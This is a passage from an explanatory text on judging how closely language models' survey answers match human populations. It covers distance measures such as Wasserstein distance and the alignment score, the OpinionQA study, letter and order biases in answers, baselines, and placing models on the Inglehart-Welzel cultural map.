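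Using a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, which is a fair reason to choose it, but it doesn't make them accurate. In the coin experiment, which used a temperature of 1, the probabilities were wrong even when the prompt included the correct figure. A model that really leans towards an answer should also keep it when the format changes. Ahnert and colleagues tested this by presenting the options as letters and as full text, in normal and reversed order, and measuring how often a model's most likely answer stayed the same. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the largest models scored 0.27 when the researchers read the first token's probabilities and 0.74 when the models had to choose a valid option. The models seem to have fairly stable answers, but the first token's probabilities are a poor guide to them.

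Survey percentages measure how many people chose each answer, not how unsure each person was. Someone who leans 70% towards agreement still ticks one box, which counts as one "agree". Even a perfect measure of one respondent's uncertainty would therefore not be comparable with the percentage of a country that agrees.

Sending a model the same default prompt 100 times is like questioning one respondent 100 times. Adding profiles to the prompt can simulate different people, but the model then has to give them different answers, including some that nobody would predict. For example, the 2016 voters whom Ahnert and colleagues found hardest to predict included a strong Democrat in California who voted for Trump and a strong Republican in Texas who voted for Clinton. A simulator that picks the most likely answer for each profile leaves out all such people. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey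 Transfer*, ordinary statistical predictors also narrowed the spread of answers, since any method with little information about a person tends to predict the average.

Base models match people's spread of answers better than instruction-tuned models do. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 59 economic questions from Pew. The models answered in free text, as in an interview, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options. The average error was between 0.42 and 0.46 for the base models and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the tuned versions. Spreading answers evenly across the options gave an error of 0.58. The base models also preserved more of the real pattern of differences between groups. But on total variation, which gives no credit for choosing a neighbouring option, they beat the even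 spread in only 11 of 21 comparisons. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the largest models behave the same way, because their base versions are not public.

The shares a model states can be read as its estimate of the public, and the test is whether that estimate is right. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6's total variation from the Pew results was 0.142, about half that of an even spread (0.271). Meister and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 guess how various groups would answer. People's average error was 0.250 and GPT-4's was 0.204. The researchers don't find GPT-4's lower error reassuring, since no one would replace a survey with people's guesses about what others think.

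A model that accurately estimates a group's answers is useful for reproducing them, but its accuracy is not evidence that its own default answers resemble the group's. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines how often the shares a model states and the probabilities it assigns to the answer options disagree even about which answer is most likely. When they do, a study that calls both "the model's opinion" will reach conflicting conclusions about the same model.

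### The model as a single respondent

If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, researchers could accept that and treat it as one respondent. They would take its usual answer to each question and ask how many real people gave the same one:

agreement = (1/Q) · Σ D(q, a(q)),

where Q is the number of questions, a(q) is the model's usual answer to question q, and D(q, a(q)) is the share of the population that chose it. On the trust question, a model that always answers "careful" again gets 60% for the Americans and 89% for the Iraqis.

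We can compare these percentages with how often Americans agree with each other. Two Americans picked at random give the same answer to the trust question 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), so the model agrees with Americans more often than the average American does. That doesn't make the model unusually American, because anyone who always gives the majority answer gets the highest possible score, and most people sometimes give a minority answer.

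Meister and colleagues object to judging a model by its most likely answer alone. In a Pew survey, 55% of respondents said that believing in God is important for being a good person, and 45% said it is not. A model that always answers "important" looks well aligned by this measure, although it does not represent the view of almost half the population. The objection is decisive when the model has to stand in for a population. It matters less when studying what a chatbot tells its users, because a user gets one answer. The single-respondent score describes that situation more directly than a distribution built from probabilities the user never sees. However, the score requires stable answers, and it does not show how narrowly a model preferred one option to another.

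Researchers can also look for respondents who give the same answer as the model to every question. There may be very few, even if the model always gives the majority answer. If 60% of a population chooses the majority answer to each of ten questions, and the answers are unrelated, only 0.6% of people (0.6¹⁰) will be in the majority on all ten. In real surveys the answers are related, which can raise or lower this figure, sometimes to zero. For example, if three people answer three questions, and each says "no" to a different question and "yes" to the other two, the majority answer is always "yes" but nobody says "yes" to all three.

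Averages of numerical answers have the same problem. If half a country rates divorce 1 out of 10 and the other half rates it 10, the national average is 5.5, though nobody gave that answer. Moon and colleagues measured the size of this problem in their noodle experiment. An artificial shopper who always bought the average number of packs matched the human average exactly, but its distribution was 2.67 packs away from the human one. A second artificial predictor, which ignored the promotions and always used the overall human distribution, was only 0.64 packs away. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 1.47 packs away, and eight of the ten models fell between the two artificial predictors.

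## Measuring the distance between a model and a population

The gap of 2.67 packs between the artificial shopper and real shoppers is a *Wasserstein distance*, one of several measures of how far apart two answer distributions are. Each measure counts different errors, so a model that ranks first on one can rank last on another.

### Measures for a single question

Take a question with N ordered options, numbered 1 to N. Let p(k) be the share of people who chose option k, and q(k) the model's share for the same option. The simplest measure is the *difference of means*:

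|Σ k · p(k) − Σ k · q(k)|.

The difference between the model's mean answer and the population's shows whether the model leans towards one end of the scale. But it reduces each distribution to a single number, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

*Kullback-Leibler divergence* compares the two distributions option by option:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(k) · log₂(p(k)/q(k)).

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures, in bits, how much more surprising the human answers are on average to someone who expects the model's distribution than to someone who expects the human one. Swapping the two distributions changes the result, so a paper has to state which comes first. A bigger problem is that the divergence is infinite if the model gives no probability to an option that even one person chose. This happens often with sampled answers, because many chatbots give the same answer in every call. Researchers can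 assign a small probability to the options the model never chose, but the result then depends on the value they pick.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* solves this by comparing both distributions with their average, m(k) = (p(k) + q(k))/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ · KL(p‖m) + ½ · KL(q‖m).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is the same whichever one comes first. It ranges from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms and from 0 to 0.69 with natural logarithms. Some software returns its square root, so values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same definition.

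Both divergences and total variation ignore the order of the answer options. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question to which everybody answers "a great deal", while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". All three measures give the two models the same distance from the public, even though the first model's answer is one step away and the second's is at the far end of the scale.

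The Wasserstein distance does count the steps. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving 10% of the answers by one option costs 0.1 and moving them by two options costs 0.2. For ordered options there is a short formula:

W(p, q) = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|, summed over k = 1 to N − 1,

where P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of answers at option k or below. Santurkar and colleagues scale this distance and average it over all n questions to get the *alignment score*:

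A = (1/n) · Σ [1 − W/(N − 1)].

The largest possible distance is N − 1, when all the people are at one end and the model is at the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

The formula treats all steps as equal, so going from "very important" to "fairly important" counts as much as going from "fairly important" to "not important". It also requires the answer options to have an order. Santurkar and colleagues place a final option such as "neither" in the middle of the scale. Options such as brands or religions have no order, so total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence is the better choice for them.

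When a question has only two options, most of these complications disappear, because the Wasserstein distance, total variation and the difference of means all equal the gap between the two percentages. On the trust question, the United States (40%) and Iraq (11%) are 29 points apart, so their alignment score would be 0.71.

### A worked example

Suppose 10% of people choose option 1, 40% choose option 2, 40% choose option 3 and 10% choose option 4. One model always picks option 2. Another picks each option 25% of the time. A third is polarised, picking options 1 and 4 40% of the time each and options 2 and 3 10% of the time each.

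To match the people's answers, 40% of the first model's answers must move one step up to option 3, 10% one step down to option 1, and 10% two steps up to option 4. The distance is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the score is 1 − 0.7/3 ≈ 0.77. For the even model, 15% of answers must move from each end to the neighbouring option, which gives a distance of 0.3 and a score of 0.90. For the polarised model, 30% must move from each end, which gives a distance of 0.6 and a score of 0.80.

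| Measure | Always option 2 | Even | Polarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence, people first | infinite | 0.28 | 1.20 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Alignment score | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Individual answers guessed correctly | 40% | 25% | 16% |

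The even and polarised models both score perfectly on the difference of means, even though the polarised one puts 80% of its answers where only 20% of people are. The polarised model and the one that always picks option 2 do equally badly on total variation, but the polarised one does better on Jensen-Shannon divergence and the alignment score. The order of these two reverses if the task is to guess what each person said. Always picking option 2 is then right 40% of the time, and no other strategy can beat that without knowing something about the person.

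So a statement that one model is "closer to the public" than another is incomplete without the measure used. The right measure depends on the purpose. The difference of means is enough for a researcher who only needs a national average, but not for one who wants to know how divided a country is.

The example also shows that a score of 0.80 means little by itself. The even model uses no information about the question and still gets 0.90. No model can score below 0.50 here, because even one that always picks an end option is at most 1.5 steps away from the people on average.

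A single person would also score poorly. If we treat one randomly chosen respondent as a "model" that always gives that respondent's answer, the average score is 0.71, lower than for any of the three models. The alignment score compares whole populations, and a single respondent, whether a person or a model, represents a population poorly.

### OpinionQA

The alignment score comes from OpinionQA, a test set that Santurkar and colleagues published in 2023. It contains 1,498 questions from fifteen rounds of Pew's American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021, on subjects such as guns, race, privacy and family life. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, the largest with 178 billion parameters, and compared them to the general public and to 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. All nine models are long out of date, so the results don't describe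 current ones, but later studies still use the method.

The researchers began with default prompting and read the option probabilities. On average, the answer letters received at least 30% of a model's probability.

The average group scored 0.949 against the whole public and the least typical group 0.865, according to *AI political opinions differ from most Americans*, a summary of the study. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.791, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further on human ratings, scored 0.700. All 60 groups were closer to the public than any of the nine models was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

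The human groups had two advantages in this comparison. Their members are part of the public they were compared with, and each group's distribution combines the answers of many people. As the worked example suggests, an individual American would probably also have scored far below 0.865.

Human feedback changed which groups OpenAI's models matched best:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
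| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model, davinci, was closest to people with little education and low incomes. The model trained on human ratings, text-davinci-003, was closest to liberal, educated and wealthier people. It was further than davinci from every group in the study, including liberals, but its distance from conservatives grew more than its distance from liberals. The usual summary, that human feedback moved the models "towards liberals", is therefore true only relative to other groups.

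Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups OpenAI's tuned model matched best resemble the people the company had reported hiring to rate answers for an earlier model, who were mostly young and had degrees. They add that this does not prove a connection, because the data behind the commercial models are not public. AI21's tuned model did not show the same shift. Some of the differences between groups' scores may also have little to do with opinions, since a model that spreads its answers almost evenly across the options will score best with the groups that are most evenly divided.

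The fall in text-davinci-003's overall score has a clearer cause. On most questions, the model put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, so its answers had almost no spread. To test whose views those answers matched, the researchers adjusted each group's distribution until nearly all of it was on the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, the model matched these adjusted distributions for liberals and moderates better than their real ones. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. The model would have looked very representative of Democrats if judged by the most common answer alone.

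The match also depended on the topic. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 leaned liberal overall but were closest to conservatives on religion.

Group prompting, which the researchers call steering, helped only a little. They selected 500 questions on which groups often disagree and asked the models to answer as members of 22 groups, using the three kinds of prompt described earlier. Nearly all models moved closer to the group they were asked to represent. But they tended to improve by a similar amount for every group, so the groups that a model had matched badly were still behind. With steering, text-davinci-003 scored from 0.732 for people without a high school diploma to 0.773 for liberals.

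Even these figures overstate how well a model matches people, because for each question the researchers kept whichever of the three prompts came closest to the human answers. That is a fair way to find out how close prompting can bring a model to those answers, but nobody could do it for a survey that has not taken place, since choosing the prompt requires the results.

The researchers regard OpinionQA as a tool for examining models, not a target for them to meet, and point out that a model cannot match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion at the same time. They also warn that models that are easy to steer might reinforce echo chambers. The formula is another reason for caution, because a developer could raise the score on many questions by spreading the model's answers more evenly across the options, without bringing them any closer to what people think.

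### Reference points

A score of 0.79 is lower than the 0.865 of the least typical human group, though it would look respectable without that comparison. Comparisons between human groups are probably the easiest reference points to understand, and the survey already contains the data needed to make them.

Another baseline is the even guesser, which gives every option the same share. A model that scores lower has done worse than guessing with no information. Researchers should say exactly what they mean by random guessing. In the worked example, spreading the answers evenly scores 0.90, but picking one option at random and sticking to it scores only 0.63 on average, which is much easier to beat. OpinionQA used the second kind of random baseline, picking one answer to each question.

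The natural baseline for a model that has to speak for a group is to ignore the group and always predict the national distribution. OpinionQA reports an alignment of 0.949 between the average group and the national population. The alignment score is symmetric, so this baseline would also average 0.949 across the groups. No steered model scored above 0.882 for any group. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the steering test used the 500 most contentious questions, on which the baseline would score lower. Still, a model told to speak for Republicans should at least beat the national distribution, and the published scores do not show that any model did.

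A reference point can also go into the score itself:

skill = (A − B)/(C − B),

where A is the model's score, B is the score of the baseline and C is the noise ceiling. A skill of 0 means that the model is no better than the baseline, and 1 means that it is as good as the sample allows. Take the even guesser as the baseline in the worked example and ignore sampling noise, so that C is 1. The polarised model's respectable 0.80 then becomes a skill of −1. A model that answered 15/35/35/15 would score 0.97 and have a skill of 0.67.

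Random guessing is too weak a baseline when the task is to predict individuals' answers. In *SocioBench*, Wang and colleagues gave fourteen models the profiles of real respondents, and the models predicted between 33% and 39% of the answers correctly, compared with 22% for random guessing. The study does not report what score one would get by always giving the most common answer. In the worked example, that method gets 40% and random guessing gets 25%, so a model that scored 38% would beat random guessing but do slightly worse than always giving the most common answer.

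The missing baseline also makes differences between topics hard to interpret. GPT-4o was right on 44.3% of the questions on citizenship and 35.3% of those on health. Random guessing was also more accurate on citizenship (25.9% against 21.2%), presumably because those questions have fewer options. Subtracting the guessing rates cuts the gap from 9 points to about 4. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the training data cover some topics better than others, but some of what remains may only reflect greater agreement among people about citizenship.

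### Models against a lookup table

The demographic lookup table described earlier is a harder test. Chen and colleagues built such tables in July 2026 for ten questions from the General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey. They filled the tables using half of the respondents and predicted the answers of people drawn from the other half. For a World Values Survey respondent, the table gives the most common answer among people of the same country, education and age group. If there are fewer than 20 such people, it gives the most common answer in the whole country.

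On the General Social Survey, the table predicted 58.9% of answers correctly. The best of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.1 points lower, which is a tie. A simple statistical model trained on the same traits did better, at 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table predicted 38.8% of answers correctly, and the four models predicted between 17% and 28%.

Yet the same models look good if the question is how closely their pooled answers match the overall distribution. The researchers asked for answers in two ways: a single answer for each profile, or a probability for every option. These are the results on the General Social Survey:

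| Model | Individuals predicted correctly, single answers | Jensen-Shannon divergence, single answers | Jensen-Shannon divergence, stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 0.090 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 0.072 | 0.016 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 0.056 | 0.023 |

With single answers, Haiku was the best of the four models at predicting individuals and the worst at matching the distribution. The reverse was true of the small Llama model. Asking for probabilities instead cut Haiku's divergence to about an eighth of its earlier value but left its accuracy on individuals almost the same (58.3%). Judged by the last column alone, all four models could seem nearly perfect. The small Llama model's figure in that column is less reliable than the others because the researchers excluded the 57% of its replies that were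 unusable.

How badly the models did on the World Values Survey also depends on the measure. Most of the survey's questions use a ten-point scale, and exact accuracy counts an answer of 7 as wrong if the person said 8. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculated the average error in scale points. It was 1.83 for the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 1.74 for the table. The table still did better, but the difference was only about 5% in the size of the error, compared with 14 percentage points in accuracy.

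The table has an unfair advantage because it contains thousands of real answers to the same question the model is tested on, and this limits what the comparison can show. The table is the better tool where a survey exists, but a model that would do worse than a table might still be the best tool available for a question nobody has asked yet. Researchers could use it for that purpose only if they had other evidence that it works on new questions.

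### When the averages look right

Moon and colleagues published their noodle experiment in June 2026. The 52 respondents saw twelve promotions and, for each one, said whether they would buy, which of three brands they would choose and how many packs they would take. The three baselines were an even spread of answers and the two artificial predictors described earlier. One predictor gave the average answer for each promotion, and the other gave the pooled human distribution.

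For the number of packs, the models' ranking depended on the measure. Qwen3-VL-8B came closest to the human averages, with an error of 0.73 packs, but ranked only fourth on the Wasserstein distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on that distance, but its error on the averages was almost twice as large, at 1.43 packs. A researcher who checked only the averages would have picked Qwen3-VL-8B and missed that all ten models reproduced the spread less well than the pooled answers did.

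A small distance can mislead when nearly everyone gives the same answer. When asked whether they would buy at all, people said yes about 95% of the time, so four models that answered yes every time had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of only 0.025. The pooled distribution scored 0.001. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest divergence of the models, at 0.003, and was the only one whose purchase rates had a statistically significant positive correlation with the human rates.

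The pooled distribution was an unusually strong baseline here because it comes from the same 52 people whose answers the models had to predict and because, as Moon and colleagues point out, the promotions changed their behaviour only modestly. If people had reacted more strongly, the pooled distribution would have been less accurate, since it ignores the promotion.

On the choice of brand, several models did beat all three baselines. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had a divergence of 0.014, compared with 0.074 for the pooled distribution. The prompt made the task easier by listing each respondent's own brand preferences, for example 50% for Shin Ramyun, 30% for Samyang and 20% for Jin. A fourth baseline that repeated those preferences would have shown how much the model added.

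## Answer order and the pull towards even answers

A model that has learned anything about people should match their answers better than the even guesser does. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tested 43 models and found that all gave answers closer to an even guesser's than to those of the American public. They also offer a simple explanation for why models had seemed to represent some groups better than others.

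### A preference for the letter A

The researchers took 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, in which the U.S. Census Bureau asks households about facts such as sex, health insurance, work and income. The human baseline came from about 3.2 million people. The models ranged from a version of GPT-2 with 110 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and also included GPT-4. As in OpinionQA, the researchers looked at the probability each model assigned to each answer option.

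People divide almost evenly on some of these questions and hardly at all on others. About half are male, but most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. *Entropy* measures how evenly answers are spread over the options:

H = −Σ p(k) · log p(k) / log N,

where p(k) is the share of option k and N is the number of options. It is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when all options are equally common. On the trust question it is 0.97 for the United States and 0.50 for Iraq.

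The entropy of a base model's answers rose with the model's size but hardly depended on the question. A given model spread its answers about as evenly on the childbirth question as on the question about sex. The researchers therefore suspected that the layout of the questions mattered more than their content.

To test this, they showed each question with its options in every possible order, while the letters still ran A, B, C from top to bottom. If only the content mattered, a model would choose each letter equally often overall. Its *A-bias* is the departure from that:

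A-bias = P(A) − 1/N,

where P(A) is the average probability of the letter A over all orders. With two options, a model that always picks A has an A-bias of 0.5, and one that never does has −0.5. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, and instruction tuning did not reduce it.

The paper illustrates the effect with the childbirth question. With "yes" as option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11, so "yes" gets 88% after rescaling. With the options swapped, A means "no" and gets 0.80, while B gets 0.15, so "yes" drops to 16%. The A-bias on this question is 0.36. A researcher who used only the first order would conclude that the model represents a population in which nearly nine in ten people had a baby last year.

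In another experiment with older base models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the letters as well, so that the top option might be labelled B. The preference for the letter A was generally stronger than the preference for the top position, especially in small models. The researchers suspected this was because "A" often begins English sentences. When they replaced the label B with "I", which begins even more sentences, the small models favoured I. Labels such as R, S and N weakened the letter effect somewhat but strengthened the position effect, so changing the letters does not solve the problem.

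### Averaging over all orders

The researchers averaged each model's answers over all orders of the options to cancel these biases. In the childbirth example, the average of 88% and 16% is 52%. Questions with more than six options have too many orders to test, so the researchers used at most 5,000, or at most 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. Survey researchers randomise the order of options because order affects people's answers too.

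After this *order adjustment*, the entropy of the base models' answers was close to 1 on every question, whatever the model's size. The instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still generally more even than people's. GPT-4's answers came closest to the census, but they were closer to it than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that always picks A averages exactly 50% after adjustment, whatever the question, so an adjusted figure near 50% does not show that a model is undecided. A strong letter bias can also make a real leaning look weaker. Suppose a model would answer "yes" 80% of the time if letters had no effect, and that the letter A multiplies the odds of an answer by 6.3, as it does in the childbirth example. The model then answers "yes" 96% of the time when "yes" is option A and 39% when it is option B, for an average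 of about 68%. Some of the evenness that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found may therefore come from the averaging itself. This weakens any claim about what the models "really" answer, but the paper's argument about human groups depends only on the adjusted answers being nearly even.

### Why an even answerer seems to resemble some groups

A model that splits every question evenly would give 50% to each option on the trust question, which is 10 points from the American figure and 39 from the Iraqi one. Its alignment score would be 0.90 with the United States and 0.61 with Iraq. A study would therefore report that the model's values are much closer to American ones, even though the model has no leaning on trust. It scores higher with the United States because Americans are more divided on the question than Iraqis.

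For Kullback-Leibler divergence, with people first and the even guesser second, the link is exact:

KL(p‖even) = (1 − H) · log₂ N.

On any one question, the group with the highest entropy is always the closest to the even guesser. Entropy is a less reliable guide to closeness under the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account. For example, a 40/40/10/10 split has the same entropy as a 10/40/40/10 split but is twice as far from an even split.

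Once order effects are averaged out, every model's answers are close to even, and such answers score best with the groups whose own answers have the highest entropy. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore argue that all models seem to represent the same groups, and that the ranking of the groups reflects how divided they are rather than anything about the model.

The researchers checked this by comparing the models with each of the 50 American states. They then repeated the test on the Pew questions from OpinionQA and on about 2,300 questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey. On all of these, the models more closely matched groups whose answers had higher entropy, and the relationship was roughly linear. Training data, instruction tuning and human feedback made little difference to which groups the models matched best.

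### What this explains in OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues found that all the base models in OpinionQA were most aligned with people on low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, and poorly aligned with widowed people and those aged 65 and over. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the best-matched groups' answers were spread more evenly across the options than those of the other income, ideology and religion groups. Widowed people and those aged 65 and over gave the least even answers among the marital-status and age groups. Earlier work had suggested that the models matched some groups better because those groups might be better represented in the training data, but choosing evenly among the options at random would produce the same pattern without any training data.

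The case is weaker for OpinionQA's best-known finding, that OpenAI's models matched liberal, educated and wealthy people best after human feedback. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that order and label biases could also explain this finding, but they did not rerun OpenAI's models on the Pew questions because of the cost. The answers of text-davinci-003, the model behind the finding, also had almost no spread, so they were far from even.

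Three of the rerun models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, were exceptions. Their scores followed the groups' entropy only after the order adjustment. Order effects may have made these models look like groups they do not resemble, or the averaging may have diluted real leanings, and the experiment cannot show which happened.

Most of the 43 models were small, and all are now old. The researchers tried eight other prompts on the open models, including an interview format and an instruction to answer as a member of an American household, and got very similar results. But they always offered lettered options and measured the probability of the next token, which later work found to be a poor guide to a model's answers. They also had to tell GPT-4 to reply with a single letter, because otherwise its five most likely tokens, the only ones OpenAI disclosed, usually included no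 answer letter.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had models fill in the census form one question at a time, with their earlier answers in the prompt. A classifier could tell the models' completed forms from real ones more than 90% of the time for every model, whether or not the answer options were shuffled.

### Later tests of order and wording

People also tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. Tjuatja and colleagues were among the first to check whether models share such biases. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite them as concluding that models' biases are generally unlike people's. For example, typos changed the models' answers but do not affect people's.

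In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put 62 World Values Survey questions to nine instruction-tuned models. They asked each question 25 times in its original form and 25 times with each of several changes, making 167,400 simulated interviews in total. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each change left the distribution of answers exactly the same.

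| Model | Options reversed | No "don't know" option | Plea not to refuse added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69 | 76 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 81 | 74 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 53 | 81 | 79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 73 | 82 |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 47 | 68 | 52 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32 | 48 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 39 | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust. That is broadly true within the Llama family, but the small Mistral model did about as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro. The measure also lowers the scores of models that vary their answers. If a model chose one of two options with an unchanging probability of 60%, two sets of 25 answers would match exactly about one time in nine. The smallest models varied more from call to call, which probably explains part of their low scores.

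All nine models preferred the last option, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They chose the same option more often when it came last than when it came first, by 5% to about 2,000% depending on the model. This bias resembles that of people who hear the options, although the models read them as text. It is also the opposite of the older models' preference for A, so researchers can't apply the same correction to every model's answers. Paraphrasing the question also changed answers, even in the largest models.

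How much this matters depends on how far apart the human groups are. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared layout effects with differences between countries. They gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered on four-point scales. They varied the layout by reversing the scale and by asking for either an option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and changing the layout often had a larger effect.

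One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so an average shift of 0.114 equals about one answer in three moving by one step. Khan and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which may exaggerate the shifts because a small change in probability can then flip the answer. Many published comparisons also take the most probable answer, so they have the same weakness.

Adding an option can also change a study's conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Khan and colleagues could not replicate the main findings when they also let the model say it was indifferent. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that rewriting questions in a yes/no format significantly changed answers across models, tasks and languages.

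Some inconsistencies are minor. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), eight prompts produced inconsistent answers to 56.3% of World Values Survey questions, but on 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its neighbours. Small shifts in both directions may largely cancel in an average over many questions, but a steady preference for the last option will not if most of the scales run the same way.

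### Evidence on current models

There is little evidence yet on the models of 2026. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested four older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 143 World Values Survey questions. He measured the average squared difference between a model's answers and a country's mean answers, with all scales running from 0 to 1. When a Mistral model reasoned in writing before it answered, its distance from the United States was 0.022 with sampled answers and 0.188 with greedy decoding. For comparison, the distance between the United States and Britain is 0.009, and the largest distance between any two countries in the study, Germany and Iran, is 0.069. The choice of decoding method could therefore make the model look either like a typical Western country or further from the United States than Germany is from Iran.

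Libovický's results show that the method is still fragile, but they don't show how newer models behave. The preference for the letter A may well be weaker now, since it was strongest in small models. Reasoning before answering may weaken it further if the model decides on an answer in words before it picks a letter. But layout still affected the answers of the models that Khan and colleagues tested, which were among the best of their time.

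Many current chatbots also have the opposite problem to evenness, because they give the same answer in nearly every call. On the trust question, this reverses the ranking of the two countries:

| Model's answers | Alignment with the United States | Alignment with Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Half "trust", half "careful" | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Always "careful" | 0.60 | 0.89 |

A model that always gives the majority answer looks most like the group whose members disagree least with each other. A researcher could therefore change which country a model seems closest to by switching from adjusted option probabilities to sampled answers.

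### Controls for a sound comparison

A study should present each question's answer options in several orders. Four options have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so researchers have to use only some of the orders when the list is long. One way is to rotate the list until each option has appeared once in every position, which takes only as many versions as there are options. For a scale from "very important" to "not at all important", reversing the order makes more sense than shuffling it, because a scrambled scale is harder to read.

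Researchers should also vary the labels and wording, for example by replacing letters with numbers or full text, paraphrasing the question, and testing it with and without a "don't know" option. *QSTN* (2025) describes a software tool that automates most of these changes. Researchers should report results both before and after averaging, so that readers can tell a model that gives balanced answers in every order from one that always picks A. For sampled answers, Libovický recommends dozens of samples per question.

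Comparing a model's scores across groups also requires the even guesser's score for each group. Suppose a model scores 0.85 with low earners and 0.80 with widowed people. If an even guesser scores 0.86 and 0.81, we can't learn anything about the model from the gap between the groups. For a chatbot that keeps repeating one answer, the equivalent comparison is with a guesser that always gives the most common answer in the whole population.

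Researchers can also use the differences between layouts to judge how much confidence a ranking deserves. If a model scores 0.02 higher with the United States than with Germany, but reversing the options changes that gap by 0.05, the study has not shown which country is closer to the model. Researchers should report every layout they tried, because Khan and colleagues show that selective reporting can give a misleading picture of a model. Asking a five-option question in five rotations and three wordings, with 30 samples of each combination, takes 450 calls, or 45,000 for a survey of 100 such questions. Reading option probabilities or asking for stated shares would take 1,500 calls for the same survey.

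## Where models land among countries

Many studies compare a model with dozens of countries by placing it on the *Inglehart-Welzel cultural map*. The map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, arranges countries by their people's values, so neighbours on it may be on different continents. Most chatbots land towards its liberal end, but their exact positions are much less certain.

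### How the map works

The map condenses ten items from the World Values Survey into two axes. The horizontal axis runs from *survival* values, which put economic and physical security first, to *self-expression* values such as tolerance and political participation. Its items are happiness, trust in people, willingness to sign petitions, acceptance of homosexuality, and a choice between national goals. The vertical axis runs from *traditional* to *secular-rational* values. Its items are the importance of God, acceptance of abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and the qualities people want children to learn. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists all ten items, and *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) gives their response scales, which range from two options for trust to ten for homosexuality.

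Because the scales differ in length, researchers first standardise each item by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A statistical method then chooses the weights. In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of the ten items on which countries differ most. The second is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining differences and is uncorrelated with the first. A country's position on an axis is

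x(c) = Σ w(k) · z(c, k),

where z(c, k) is country c's standardised average on item k and w(k) is the item's weight.

Studies build the map in different ways, so distances on one map can't be compared directly with distances on another. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, used principal components for 88 countries and then rescaled the result to fit the published map, which puts the average country at 0.38 on the horizontal axis and −0.01 on the vertical one. Daryani and colleagues gave all the components of an axis equal weight, and the countries on their map lie roughly between −0.7 and 0.7 on both axes. A gap of 0.5 is therefore large on Daryani and colleagues' map but small on Nguyen and Ahmad's.

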